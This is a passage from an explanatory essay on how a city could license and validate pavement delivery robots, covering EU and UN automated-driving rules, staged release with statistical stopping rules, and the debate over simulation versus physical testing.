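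In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for automated parking. Testers take the smallest road user that the system is meant to detect and place it behind bends and at the tops and bottoms of ramps, where sensors are likely to pick it up late.

These physical tests can expose serious mistakes and check whether the vehicle matches its documents, but there are too few of them to measure a failure rate. The regulation requires evidence that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Most of that evidence must come from the manufacturer, and much of it may be simulated.

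The new UN rules depend even more on the manufacturer's argument. According to the session reports that GlobalAutoRegs quotes, the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing. A separate entry, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers a European Commission proposal to explain how authorities would confirm a manufacturer's claims under Regulation 185. The proposal would let them use virtual tests, within the simulator's scope and capability.

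A fixed list of tests is easy to enforce, but it leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. A safety case can address one robot's weak brakes, but only if the reviewers know enough to ask about them. The city should probably require every robot to pass a short list of physical tests and also have the company's safety argument reviewed independently.

The city has to work this out largely by itself, since the EU regulation doesn't cover pavement robots. UN experts concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

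### Releasing the robot in stages

Release can happen in stages. Since 2022, the EU's rules have done this crudely by limiting driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. In the March amendment, the European Commission lifted this limit for automated parking, where vehicles drive at 30 km/h at most.

The delivery company could plan four stages. The numbers are based on assumed rates of 25 deliveries per robot per day and eight encounters per 100 deliveries, as in its first street trials. "Failure" again means stopping less than half a metre short. At every stage, any contact with a person halts the whole fleet.

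| Stage | Scale | Condition for moving on | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site | One robot and dummies, 16 days | 800 close calls passed | Any failure, or any stop more than half a metre closer than predicted |
| Supervised operation | 20 robots, each with an attendant, 75 days | 3,000 encounters | One failure: pause and investigate. Two: return to the closed site |
| Limited operation | 100 robots on a few streets with remote operators, 50 days | 10,000 encounters | Four failures: return to supervised operation |
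| Full operation | 500 robots on all licensed pavements | None | Seven failures in a month: suspend the service |

We can check these rules by calculating how often they would stop a safe robot and an unsafe one. During supervised operation, a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the city's limit would average 0.3 failures in 3,000 encounters and have a 3.7% chance of two or more. A robot that fails ten times as often would have an 80% chance of two or more. In limited operation, the rule would stop the first robot 2% of the time and the second 99%.

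In full operation, the fleet has about 30,000 encounters a month, so a fleet that just meets the city's limit would average three failures a month. Suspending the service at the first failure would ground that fleet nearly every month. If the threshold is seven failures, it has a 3% chance of suspension in any month, and a fleet that fails three times as often has a 79% chance. The worse fleet could still run for a month or two before being suspended, so the city may prefer a stricter rule and accept more false alarms.

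Supervised operation can make the robot look safer than it is. Pedestrians may give more room to a robot with a person walking behind it, and an attendant who presses the stop button prevents the failure the company is trying to count. The company should count each intervention as a failure unless it can show from the recording that the robot would have stopped in time. Showing this usually requires simulating the rest of the encounter, so the simulator's accuracy matters here too.

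Monitoring can also test step 5 directly. After each encounter, the company compares where the robot stopped with where the simulator predicted it would stop. If the prediction was 1.6 metres short and the robot stopped 0.9 metres short, it met the city's requirement but broke the half-metre assumption. Such cases give the company a chance to find a problem before anyone gets hurt. If none occurs in 10,000 encounters, the assumption fails in at most about 0.03% of encounters. That bound is much lower than the 1% from the original 300 stops but still three times the limit, so the company has to keep checking.

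Monitoring works only if someone is required to report the results and act on them. The European Commission requires manufacturers to collect data on safety-relevant incidents, report them to the authorities and be able to update vehicles already on the road. Draft UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences.

### When a change requires new real tests

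After a change, the company should go through its safety case and find every step whose evidence came from the old version. A new driving policy undermines step 4, because the 800 real close calls show how the old policy braked, but the bench tests of the brakes still apply. As with software releases, evidence that the two policies are alike could reduce the number of new trials.

A new camera affects the filmed encounters and every test that depended on detection. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to sensor components or their installation options, which can include the material around a sensor and its surface finish. The authority then has to reassess them. A new bumper could therefore require new tests even if the software stays the same.

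Simulator updates are easy to overlook because the robot hasn't changed. The real-world halves of old paired trials remain valid, and the company can rerun the simulated halves overnight. But the new version may classify different encounters as close calls. Suppose 0.5% of all encounters change from comfortable stops in the old version to close calls in the new one. The 800 trials didn't include any of these, so in the worst case they could add 50 failures per 10,000 encounters. The company has to stage a sample of these encounters before it can use the new version in its case for release.

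The European Commission requires manufacturers to store every simulator version that produced data for certification and to be able to trace each result to its version. Without such records, the company couldn't tell which of its million simulated encounters came from the version with the coarse time step.

Evidence also goes out of date when the company changes nothing. Brakes wear, lenses get scratched and electric scooters appear on streets that had none when the company filmed them. The EU regulation therefore requires processes to manage wear and new traffic situations throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer's safety management certificate lasts at most three years before it needs renewal. The city could likewise give the company's licence an expiry date.

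### The dispute over the cost of real tests

Some researchers argue for relying on simulation on safety grounds. In *Exiting the Simulation*, Chakra (2022) says that assessing driverless cars through real driving, across changing environments and rare situations, is prohibitively expensive and dangerous. Lambertenghi and colleagues value simulation because it makes hazardous situations reproducible, which street tests can rarely do. Delaying driverless cars can also lead to more deaths. Chakra notes that nearly 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. If driverless cars took over a tenth of that driving and halved its death rate, each year of delay would mean about 1,850 additional deaths.

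But if the cars instead raised the death rate by half, releasing them a year too early would cause the same number of extra deaths. The argument from delay therefore needs good evidence that the cars are safer, and part of that evidence has to come from real tests. Chakra also cites an estimate that human error causes over 90% of crashes, but this doesn't show that a machine would avoid them. He acknowledges that driverless cars may perform worse than people in many cases and bring new risks.

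Too little testing also shifts risk onto pedestrians, who never agreed to take part but face the failures the developer didn't look for. The developer, meanwhile, gains most from an early release. The EU regulation allows road tests only if they involve no risk to other road users. Taken literally, this would rule out every test in traffic, so authorities have to decide how much risk they will accept. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules but calls them the start of an evolving framework, not "definitive validation" of the technology.

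Staged release answers much of the objection about delay. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and raised the death rate for that share by half, there would be about five extra deaths a day, and a good monitoring system would detect this within weeks. Starting with a much smaller fleet would limit the harm done before the problem was detected, though detection would take longer. If the cars turned out to be safer, the public would get some of the benefit during the trial.

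Delay is a weak reason to skip the delivery robot's closed-site trials, because a late parcel rarely hurts anyone. The trials take 16 days and use dummies in place of pedestrians. Without them, the robot's first close call on wet leaves would involve a real person.
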